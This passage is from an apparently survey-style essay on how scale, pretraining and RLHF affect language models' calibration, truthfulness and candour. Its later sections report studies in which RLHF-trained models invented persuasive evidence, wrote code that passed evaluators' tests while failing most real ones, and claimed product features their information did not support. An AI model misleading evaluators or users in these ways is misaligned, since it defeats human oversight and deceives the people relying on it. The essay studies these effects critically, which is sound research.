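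From the smallest model to the largest, ECE on ARC fell by 95%, while AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.66. Shen concludes that calibration improved because accuracy rose towards a fixed level of confidence, not because larger models hedged more. Gemma 3 12B got 89.2% of the ARC questions right with an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was almost useless for finding its mistakes.

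If confidence hardly changes, calibration should get worse on harder questions, where accuracy drops. The Gemma model's accuracy fell to 67.1% on TruthfulQA, and its ECE rose to 0.262. Nine of the eleven models had a higher ECE on TruthfulQA than on ARC, and the two exceptions were 1B models that were close to guessing on both.

The improvement in calibration with size seems to be real in the base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested, at least for the probabilities the models give to lettered options. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration error across the BIG Bench tasks, so the models weren't simply reporting one level of confidence that happened to suit the easier tasks. Their charts also compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. The largest models stayed close to the diagonal, where the two are equal, whereas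 a model with the same confidence in everything would produce a single point.

The Pythia result on MMLU is harder to interpret. Accuracy stayed near 25% while ECE fell, because the larger models gave lower probabilities to their chosen answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be more aware of what they can do. But the larger models may only have stopped favouring one answer letter without evidence for it. A model that gave each of the four options 25% on every question would be almost perfectly calibrated at that level of accuracy, yet its confidence would be the same on questions it got right and questions it got wrong. AUROC would distinguish these explanations, but Zhu and colleagues measured only accuracy and ECE.

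Shen's correction of the stated confidences shows that a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A logistic regression, fitted on 200 questions with known answers, converted each model's stated confidence into a new one. For Gemma 3 1B on ARC, this cut ECE from 0.687 to 0.030. The model was right on only 25.5% of the questions, so the corrected confidence mostly reflected that it was guessing. AUROC stayed at 0.516 because the correction never changes which of two answers has the higher confidence. Shen then looked for a confidence threshold above which each model could answer alone, with a statistical guarantee (at 95% confidence) that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, all with the 7B or 14B Qwen model. None had one when the limit was 10%.

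### Do larger models separate right answers from wrong ones?

Kadavath and colleagues also had their base models answer questions, then showed each model its own answers and asked whether they were true. The answers a model rated more than 50% likely to be true were much more accurate than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take this as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. If they are right, the trend for this kind of task is the opposite of what the lag hypothesis predicts.

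However, the gap can grow without any improvement in checking. Suppose a model always accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. If 5% of its answers are right, 12% of the accepted ones are right, a gain of seven points. If 50% of its answers are right, 73% of the accepted ones are right, a gain of 23 points. The model is no better at telling right from wrong in the second case, but it has more right answers to accept. But they also found that models of every size could judge small models' answers more easily than large models' answers, so a large model has harder answers to judge when it checks its own work.

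A different experiment avoids the problem by using AUROC. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and trained the models to predict, from the question alone, how likely they were to answer correctly. They then tested these predictions on arithmetic, on Python programming and on LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a story passage. AUROC generally rose with model size on all three. The 52B model scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.69 on Python and 0.61 on LAMBADA. Its calibration on the unfamiliar tasks was often poor, mostly because it was underconfident, so its ability to rank questions carried over better than its confidence levels did.

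A model could do well on this test by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of about equal ability with different pretraining data, and had each predict both its own success and the other's. The models were slightly better at predicting their own, which suggests that some of what the predictor learned was specific to the model. This matters for the lag hypothesis because pretraining text can't supply that kind of information. The models needed training on their own results to make these predictions. The experiment therefore shows that they could learn to recognise their limits, and that larger ones learned this better, but not that pretraining alone teaches them to act on what they know.

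In chat models, discrimination improves with capability even where calibration doesn't. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested 14 chat models in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness on Multiple-Choice Q&A*, and accuracy correlated at 0.83 with AUROC but only −0.21 with calibration error. With so few models, the data would also fit a true correlation with calibration error as strong as about −0.67, so the result doesn't rule out a substantial relationship. Capability seemed to matter more than parameter count. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B both answered about 58% of the questions correctly and had AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.69, although the Llama 2 model is nearly nine times larger.

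### Calibration over long texts

The results so far concern short answers. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) examines whether base models stay calibrated while they write hundreds of tokens. It compares a model's log loss on human text with its entropy, the average of −ln p over text the model generates. The two would be equal if the model's probabilities were correct. Suppose a model gives token A a 70% probability and token B 30%, but A is right only 60% of the time. Its entropy is 0.611 nats and its loss is 0.696, so it is overconfident. When entropy is higher than the loss, the model is underconfident, and its text tends to become incoherent.

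Cao and colleagues gave base models from four families the opening of a Wikipedia passage, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and had them write up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose as the text grew longer, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. In pretraining, a model always predicts the next token of human text, but when it generates, it has to continue from its own output. One strange token then makes the next predictions less certain, and the errors build up.

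Their explanation for how this changes with scale uses a simplified model that goes off course whenever it produces a token it saw only once in training. These are singletons, like the birthdays that appear once in a training set. Suppose the i-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With m training tokens, the probability of producing a singleton then shrinks in proportion to

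m^(1/α − 1).

For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps, because it keeps adding new rare items. For the programming solutions, α was about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3.

The measurements roughly agreed. Averaged over the model families, calibration error scaled as model size to the power of about −0.05 on the two kinds of prose and −0.3 on code. Making a model ten times larger would cut the error by about 11% on prose and by half on code. The exponent on prose differed between generations of models. It was about zero for Pythia and Llama 2, and about −0.13 for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Over the whole Qwen range, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, an exponent of −0.13 would cut the error almost in half. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families benefit from cleaner and less varied data late in pretraining. Only Pythia's training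 details are public, so they can't separate the effect of data from that of size.

For prose, this is some of the better evidence for the weak form of the lag hypothesis. Larger models write better text, but their calibration over long passages improves slowly or not at all, and no reward is involved. The error is underconfidence, so it has little bearing on the incentive hypothesis. Nakkiran and colleagues also found underconfidence when base models reasoned before answering. This may have the same cause, since a chain of reasoning is another long text that the model has to continue from its own output. Instruction tuning lowers entropy but raises log loss, and Cao and colleagues found that entropy ended up too low in the largest models.

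## Which faults of judgment does pretraining itself teach?

Even a well-calibrated base model can repeat popular errors, because its training text contains them. The imitation hypothesis explains these errors more simply than the incentive hypothesis does, because they can arise without any reward.

### Imitative falsehoods

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, separate two reasons a model might give a false answer. One is that it hasn't learned the task well enough. When they asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, to multiply 1241 by 123, it answered 14,812 instead of 152,643 because it hadn't learned multiplication well enough. A better predictor would make fewer such mistakes. The other reason is that the false answer is likely in the training text. A better predictor should produce these answers, called imitative falsehoods, more often.

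Lin and colleagues' test has 817 questions in 38 categories, all chosen because some people get them wrong through a misconception. One question asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The researchers graded an answer as true if it contained no false claim, so the small model's empty reply passed, as would "I have no comment". They graded separately whether each answer was informative.

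| GPT-3 version | True | Informative | Both | Share of informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3B | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7B | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175B | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |
| 175B, prompted to be truthful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 34% |

The test became known for the result in the "True" column, that larger models were less truthful. The smallest model scored higher overall because it gave more empty answers. The last column, which follows from the others, shows that GPT-3's informative answers were true about a fifth of the time at every size, so they didn't become more accurate with scale, or much less accurate.

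The multiple-choice version is better evidence that scale does harm. Lin and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to prewritten true and false answers, so a model couldn't raise its score by being vague. Larger models still did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 12% less truthful than a related model with 125 million, and no model did significantly better than guessing.

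The questions may have been unfair to large models, because Lin and colleagues had thrown out those that the 175B GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. That left 437 questions, to which they added 380 that they hadn't tried on any model. On the added questions, the average truth score still fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest. They also changed one to three words in existing questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these. So the larger models seem to have done worse on the original questions because of the misconceptions in them, not because of their form.

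### Larger models and later models

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested all eight sizes of the Pythia models, which have no post-training, at eight points in pretraining, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. Larger models scored lower on both multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA. Scores also fell as training went on, and they fell faster in the larger models.

The same pattern appeared on a task called Memo Trap, which asks a model to end a famous quotation with an unexpected word, such as "heavy" after "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that has learned the quotation well is more likely to write "fonder". Imitation can therefore interfere with following instructions even when no misconception is involved. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie and Lyzhov, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and lists imitation of undesirable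 patterns in the training data as one of four likely causes.

The downward trend on TruthfulQA didn't continue. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, but trained on more text, so it used about the same amount of computation. Without examples in the prompt, Gopher scored 29.5% and Chinchilla 43.6%. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) attributes the gain to better modelling of the pretraining data alone.

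Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, found more reversals when they ran eleven tasks from the contest on Google's PaLM, with up to 540 billion parameters. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. On several tasks, the largest model was still no better than the smallest. They speculate that tasks where performance falls and then rises contain an easier "distractor" task. On this account, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models do the distractor, and large models learn to ignore it. On TruthfulQA, the distractor would be to continue the question with whatever people usually write.

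Most chat models have done better still. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits post-training with improvements in factuality. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists TruthfulQA scores of 62.9% for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and 67.0% for Qwen2-72B Instruct. The human participant in the original study gave true answers to 94% of the questions. These percentages come from different versions of the test, and newer models may have seen the questions in training, because the questions have been public since 2021. Even so, Ren and colleagues found a +81% correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores, the reverse of the original result.

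Post-training can also lower TruthfulQA scores. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) put three Pythia models and LLaMA-7B through SFT and then either PPO or DPO, using general preference data from Anthropic. Accuracy fell by 25% on average, and SFT, which trained the models to imitate chat responses, caused most of the drop.

### Is there a critical size?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, a preprint with a single author, goes beyond the U shape and claims that there is a threshold. Amin takes neighbouring sizes in a model family and divides the change in TruthfulQA by the change in HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a short description:

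γ = change in TruthfulQA / change in HellaSwag.

If the HellaSwag score rises by ten points while the TruthfulQA score falls by two, γ is −0.2. Amin treats HellaSwag as a measure of reasoning, so a negative γ means that truthfulness falls as reasoning improves. He reports that, across 63 base models from 16 families, γ is generally negative below a critical size and positive above it. The critical size is about 3.5 billion parameters for Pythia, 0.12 billion for OPT and 7 billion for Falcon.

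Some model families, including Microsoft's Phi and Qwen3, show no negative phase, which Amin attributes to their curated training data. He also reports that Gemma 4, with 4 billion parameters, resembles ordinary models of 13 billion or more, and he attributes this to its architecture and distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). If cleaner text does remove the conflict, that would be good evidence for the imitation hypothesis.

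However, the design doesn't establish a threshold, even in Pythia, the family with the most detailed results. Amin's main evidence there is a −0.989 correlation between the two scores across all eight sizes. Two of those models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, are above the supposed threshold, where the scores should rise together. But with a correlation so close to −1, nearly all the models lie close to one falling line, so any reversal would have to be small. The 95% interval for the threshold, 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters, also extends past the largest Pythia model. Michaelov and Bergen also found that larger Pythia models lost more accuracy during training, although the straight-line fit they used could miss an upturn in the last two sizes.

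γ is also sensitive to noise because it is a ratio of two differences. With 817 questions, a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A one-point change between neighbouring models could therefore easily be chance, yet it determines the sign of γ. Some families have only three or four models, so a single noisy score can move the threshold a long way or create a false one.

Amin offers the OLMo models as independent confirmation. HellaSwag scores rose by 13.9 points between the 1B and 7B versions while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%, which makes γ zero. But this compares only two models, and Amin used OLMo's own scores to set the boundary that OLMo is meant to confirm. When a family shows no reversal, he places its threshold at or below the smallest model tested. The threshold can therefore lie outside the data, which makes it hard to refute.

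The evidence on what changes the threshold has similar weaknesses. Dividing both scores by model width turns the negative correlations positive, but Amin concedes that dividing two bounded scores by the same growing number can itself create a positive correlation. He also compares the "coupling" of Qwen2.5 at 1.5 billion parameters (0.025) with that of Qwen3 at 1.7 billion (0.830). These values appear to describe similarity between internal activations rather than γ, and Amin acknowledges that the two generations differ in more than their data. His claim that the positive phase extends to frontier models rests on coding and science tests, which do not measure truthfulness.

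The negative correlation in smaller models is probably real, but it doesn't have to reflect a conflict between reasoning and truthfulness. The plausible continuation is the right answer on HellaSwag but often the wrong one on TruthfulQA. A model that gets better at judging what people are likely to write should therefore score higher on HellaSwag and lower on TruthfulQA, as the imitation hypothesis predicts.

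### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Comparing models of different sizes can't show whether a chat model's faults come from its base model or from the examples used in SFT. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate these two sources for cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgment. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, using three random seeds for every combination. Models with the same base should show similar biases if the biases come from pretraining, while models fine-tuned on the same data should if the biases come from that data.

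Itzhak and colleagues tested the models for 32 biases. To test anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation, either directly or after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the average responses to the two prompts, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They then compared the models' whole patterns of scores.

Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. The silhouette score measures how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, with values near 0 meaning almost no separation. It was 0.104 when models were grouped by base model, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data and 0.014 when grouped at random. The ordering was the same for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fully fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

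Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come from pretraining and that fine-tuning only adjusts them. Swapping the fine-tuning datasets between the two base models supports a weaker conclusion, that the choice of base model affects the biases more than the choice between these two datasets. The groups overlap heavily even when the models are sorted by base model, and the two base models differ in architecture as well as in pretraining text.

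The biases were also barely visible before fine-tuning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On one measure of it, for valid arguments, the OLMo base model scored 0.04 and the T5 base model scored −0.03. After the original developers fine-tuned them, the models scored −0.32 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues assume that each base model already had a hidden tendency. That assumption fits the results of the swap, but SFT still turned a negligible bias into a large one. The study used no rewards, so applying two different rewards to each of two base models would test the incentive hypothesis more directly.

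### Can a model repeat a myth and still represent the truth?

A defender of the incentive hypothesis can reply that pretraining teaches a model to predict text, not to tell the truth. The model may still represent the correct answer, and it might give that answer if its task were to predict what a careful expert would write.

There is some evidence that a model can use what it has learned about the truth. Prompting the 175B GPT-3 to be truthful raised the share of true answers from 20% to 58% without changing any weights. More than half of those true answers were uninformative, though, so much of the gain came from answers that said little. Among informative answers, the true share rose from 19% to 34%, but the model may have avoided the questions it was most likely to get wrong. The calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' largest base models on TruthfulQA is also suggestive. Their prompts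 listed the true answer alongside the myth.

Amin claims to have reached this knowledge directly by adding a "truth direction" to the activations of Pythia 410M, and says this corrected 60% of misaligned outputs. But 60% is the share of outputs that changed, whether or not the change corrected them. In one of his examples, the prompt begins a deduction from the premises that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds, and the altered model continues by calling the Antarctic a paradise for penguins.

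Studies that changed what the model learns to produce give stronger support. Lin and colleagues report that Anthropic's model, like GPT-3, scored lower as it grew, but that it improved with size at the largest scales after the developers trained it to behave as if it always had a prompt encouraging honesty. This method, context distillation, uses imitation instead of a reward. *WebGPT* (2021) reports that GPT-3 models given a web browser and trained on human feedback gave answers that were both true and informative more often as they grew, while GPT-3 alone did not. The browser may explain much of that improvement.

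Rewards can produce a similar gap between what a model represents and what it writes. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the association between a model's claims and facts it had seen. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 after, while a multiple-choice test of its beliefs suggested that the model hadn't become much more confused about the truth. So when a chat model represents the truth but writes something else, a researcher can't tell from that alone whether pretraining or a reward is responsible.

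The reply explains imitative falsehoods well, but it doesn't support the incentive hypothesis, which attributes faults to post-training rewards. It replaces that hypothesis with the broader claim that models learn what their training objective favours. Next-token prediction is also an objective, so the imitation hypothesis becomes one case of this claim rather than a rival to it. The broader claim is still testable, because it predicts that changing the training target will change the fault even if model size stays the same. The context distillation result fits that prediction. But the objective isn't the only factor, since Chinchilla did much better than Gopher with the same training objective.

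A narrower incentive hypothesis could still be right if rewards add faults that the base model didn't have. On truthfulness, the largest GPT-3 gave false answers to about 80% of the questions under the standard prompt, so a chat model that repeats a third of the myths may still be an improvement on its base model. Calibration is a better place to look for damage from rewards, because base models start out well calibrated on questions like those in their training data.

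## What do rewards for human approval do to calibration and candour?

A reward for human approval does not require a model's confidence to match its accuracy. It could harm calibration by concentrating the model's probability on fewer answers, or by making the model state more confidence in its answers. It could also harm candour, which here means reporting the information one has even when the listener would prefer something else.

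### From a mild preference to near certainty

In RLHF, developers fit the reward model R to people's comparisons by minimising −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). The difference between two responses' rewards then predicts how often people will choose one over the other. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, and a difference of 1 predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time.

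Developers then train the model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point, which is usually the SFT model. Let p(y) be the starting model's probability for a response y, and π(y) the trained model's. RLHF maximises the average, over the trained model's responses, of

R(y) − β ln(π(y)/p(y)),

where β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, moving probability from one response to another can't help, which means this quantity is the same for every response. Solving for π gives

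π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(R(y)/β).

So the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. DPO builds in the same relation. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) write DPO's implicit reward as β log(π/p), which rearranges to the same formula.

Suppose the starting model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two possible answers, and on questions like this the first answer is right 70% of the time, so the model is calibrated. Now suppose the first answer has a reward advantage of 1 on all these questions, perhaps because it sounds more familiar, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the first answer's odds by exp(1/0.5), about 7.39, which raises its probability to 94.5%. Training gives the model no information about which questions are exceptions, so the first answer is still right 70% of the time and the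 model is overconfident by 24.5 percentage points.

The raters in this example reasonably choose the first answer 73% of the time, which is close to how often it is right. The overconfidence comes from β, because training adds the reward advantage divided by β to the answer's logit. With β at 2, the model's probability of giving that answer would rise only to 79%, and with β at 0.1 it would exceed 99.9%.

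Even a perfectly accurate reward can have this effect. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the first answer averages 0.7 and the second 0.3. If the model can't distinguish the questions, training on this average advantage of 0.4 raises its confidence in the first answer to 84%.

Developers may not notice the problem, because accuracy can improve at the same time. A model that gives the first answer 70% of the time and the second 30% is right on 58% of its attempts. One that gives the first answer 94.5% of the time is right on 68%, but its log loss is higher, at 0.91 nats compared with 0.61.

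Some of this damage is superficial. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change which questions the model is more confident about, and raising the temperature (dividing every logit by a constant) reverses much of the increase. In the example, dividing by 3.4 brings 94.5% back to 70%. The repair is only approximate, since a question that started at 60% would end up at 67%. Consistent with this, Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF model's calibration looked very poor until they adjusted the temperature.

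The formula describes an ideal that real training may not reach, and real reward advantages vary from question to question. The formula shows that rewarding approval can cause overconfidence, but how much it causes has to be measured.

### Output probabilities before and after

OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives the best-known measurement. The probabilities that the pretrained model gave to the answer letters on a subset of MMLU had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, which rose to 0.074 after post-training. The two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice questions in a separate set of exams, so the loss of calibration probably doesn't reflect a change in what the model knew.

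OpenAI didn't publish a figure for GPT-4 after SFT alone, so SFT could have caused some or all of the increase. The same post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, although OpenAI hadn't checked whether the post-training data contained the test questions. If that improvement is real, GPT-4 became both more truthful and less well calibrated during post-training.

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They sampled twelve answers to each question and treated a wide spread of meanings as a sign of uncertainty. AUROC fell from 0.875 for the base model to 0.792 for the chat model on TriviaQA, and from 0.778 to 0.681 on Natural Questions. The chat model's uncertainty was therefore a worse guide to which answers were wrong. This is a difference in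 discrimination, which is what AUROC measures, though Cox and colleagues call it a difference in calibration.

A uniform reward advantage wouldn't change the order of the model's underlying probabilities, but it could still cause a loss like this, because twelve samples give only a rough estimate of them. With the example's numbers, a question that starts at 70% ends at 94.5%, and one that starts at 60% ends at 91.7%. All twelve samples would then agree about half the time on the first question and about a third of the time on the second. When all twelve agreed on both questions, the two would look equally certain.

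Cox and colleagues recovered some of the lost information by spreading the twelve samples over six paraphrases of each question. This raised the chat model's AUROC to 0.836 on TriviaQA and 0.731 on Natural Questions. The base model's AUROC barely changed, so the gap between the two models roughly halved. The chat model's answers depended more on the wording of the question than the base model's did, and repeating a single wording had hidden part of its uncertainty. This comparison doesn't separate SFT from RLHF either.

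Studies of other models disagree even about the effect of post-training as a whole. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports that various post-trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B are overconfident. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base models, across model sizes and for all three of the study's methods of estimating uncertainty.

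That seems to contradict Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that calibration got worse in Qwen3 30B. How the studies measured confidence may explain some of the difference. A base model hasn't been trained to follow instructions, so it is at a disadvantage in any test where it has to report its confidence. Comparing the probabilities of answer letters doesn't require the model to follow instructions.

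Studies that test the stages separately disagree about which one harms calibration more. Nakkiran and colleagues found serious miscalibration in Mistral-7B after DPO but not after SFT alone, whereas Zhu and colleagues found that SFT did most of the harm in LLaMA-7B and RLHF added little. The formula suggests that a small added effect doesn't necessarily mean the reward favours overconfidence less. The reward advantage that raises an answer's probability from 70% to 94.5% would raise one already at 95% by only about four points. If SFT has already made a model overconfident, an equally strong reward can therefore barely change the ECE.

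### Do reward models prefer stated confidence?

Users and automated agents usually see only the text a model writes, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, so they rely on the confidence it expresses in words. Preference training can directly change those words, because the reward model scores them as part of the response.

Leng and colleagues tested this using RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is labelled better. They added a high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3) confidence score to each response and recorded which version a reward model preferred. They did this with ArmoRM, a reward model for PPO, and Tulu 2 DPO 7B, a chat model whose probabilities imply a reward.

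| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response when neither has a score | 92% | 75% |
| Prefers high confidence on the same better response | 97% | 60% |
| Prefers high confidence on the same worse response | 87% | 59% |
| Prefers the better response when it has low confidence and the worse one has high | 41% | 64% |

A preference for high confidence on a good answer is reasonable. The third row is the evidence of bias, since a reward model that rewarded calibration would usually prefer low confidence on a bad answer. For ArmoRM, the added number often outweighed the difference in quality between the two responses. The bias was much weaker in the Tulu model.

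The test doesn't show that the bias comes from people. Leng and colleagues note that training data for reward models rarely includes confidence scores, so ArmoRM may have generalised badly to an unfamiliar format. Human raters may still contribute to the bias, since *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people approved flawed responses that sounded assertive.

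*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer when only its opening phrase varied. They relied on it 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 64% after "I believe it's" and 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Most of the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Relying less on a hedged answer is sensible. But if raters also gave lower marks to answers they wouldn't rely on, an honest "I'm not sure" would reduce the model's reward. The reliance figures make it plausible that raters do this, but don't establish it.

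Rewarding high stated confidence whether or not the answer is right also makes the ratings less informative. Suppose a model can rate its confidence only as 9 or 6 out of 10. It gives a 9 after 60% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.65. If a 9 always earns an extra reward of 1, and β is again 0.5, the ideal policy gives a 9 after 92% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, and AUROC falls to 0.58. Adjusting each stated number afterwards can undo the uniform change in answer probabilities but not this change, because many more wrong answers now have the same 9 as right ones.

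### Stated confidence after PPO

Leng and colleagues first compared existing models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The SFT models' stated confidence varied fairly widely, while the versions trained further with PPO or DPO mostly rated their confidence near the top of the scale.

They then trained SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PPO and tested them on six datasets, with and without reasoning before the answer. They report that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but their detailed results are mixed. Compared with the SFT models, ECE rose in only 11 of 24 comparisons, although AUROC fell in 15.

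This is partly because the SFT models were already extremely confident. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. When Llama reasoned through the school word problems in GSM8K, this sum was 98.5% after SFT and 99.6% after PPO. Confidence did not fall, so ECE dropped from 0.437 to 0.257 only because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%.

In a second PPO run, Leng and colleagues kept the same reward model but changed a quarter of the single-turn training prompts to ask for a confidence score, so the reward model regularly scored statements of confidence. After this run, ECE was higher than after SFT in 15 of the 24 comparisons. On professional-knowledge questions that Llama answered directly, the sum of accuracy and ECE was 91% after both SFT and ordinary PPO, but nearly 100% after the second run. AUROC was 0.50, so the stated confidence no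 longer helped to identify wrong answers.

The two runs started from the same SFT model and used the same reward model, so the difference is good evidence that an approval reward can inflate stated confidence when that confidence is part of what is scored. The effect was smaller in Mistral, where ECE rose in only half of the comparisons. In ordinary PPO, the reward is rarely applied to numerical confidence, and that confidence may stay close to its level after SFT.

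Leng and colleagues' mixed results don't contradict the GPT-4 result, which concerned answer probabilities. A reward can sharpen those probabilities without changing the confidence a model states. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work showing that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than their answer probabilities.

### Making wrong answers more convincing

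A reward for approval can also change how a model argues for its answers. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes models more accurate or only more convincing. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and in their programming task, it wrote a Python solution. They fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to imitate good responses, then trained them with PPO.

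The reading task used two reward models. One imitated careful human judgments of such arguments, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' responses. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed two simple tests, which stood in for the checks the evaluators tended to make.

The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. They sampled 250 questions for each task and gave the readers three minutes per question and the students ten. RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it had a large effect on the evaluators.

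| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in the model's accuracy can't explain the results there. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance at choosing between the two answers. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors after RLHF, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the increase. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the new outputs as on the old ones.

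Before RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more persuasive. One model made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. The wrong programs also became harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed 26.8% of the full test set, compared with 58.3% for the one written before, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

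Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. Because this control changes the reward but keeps the training method, it supports the incentive hypothesis more directly than any comparison of base and chat models. It also shows that the problem comes from the gap between approval and correctness rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

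The study's models are small and old by current standards, and evaluators with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. The programming reward was an automatic check, so that result is about weak graders in general, including hurried people.

The models may simply have learned a style that people find convincing, whether the answer is right or wrong. The results don't show that the models represented their answers as wrong and hid this. A probe of internal activations almost perfectly detected sabotaged code from a deliberately corrupted model, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF model's wrong programs. A failed probe is only weak evidence that the model had no such representation.

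### Claims that depart from the available information

*Machine Bullshit* provides a more direct test of candour, because its researchers controlled what the model had been told. An assistant helped a user shop for a product with a particular feature. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest item had the feature, lacked it, or had no entry for it. The researchers tested 1,200 scenarios in all three versions, before and after RLHF for immediate user satisfaction, and used another language model to classify the assistant's claims. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

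| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature was present | Left it uncertain | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

The middle row shows whether the assistant abstained when it had no information. It usually did before RLHF and rarely did afterwards. Its claims also became a much less reliable guide to what it had been told. The three cases were equally common in the test, so when the assistant claimed the feature was present, its information supported the claim about 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards. If it had made that claim every time, the figure would have been 33%.

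The researchers estimated the model's beliefs from its answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions. After RLHF, these beliefs changed much less than the model's claims did. The model asserted claims more often at every level of belief, especially when its belief was low. A study that measured only the calibration of the answer probabilities could therefore have missed most of the damage.

The lag hypothesis doesn't easily explain these results, because the relevant information was in the prompt and the model's size didn't change. The results don't show that every approval reward does this much harm, because this training rewarded immediate satisfaction in a setting where good news pleases the customer. Raters who could check the product would have had reason to mark false claims down. The behaviour resembles sycophancy, although these users had expressed a wish rather than an opinion.

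## At which stage of training does sycophancy arise?

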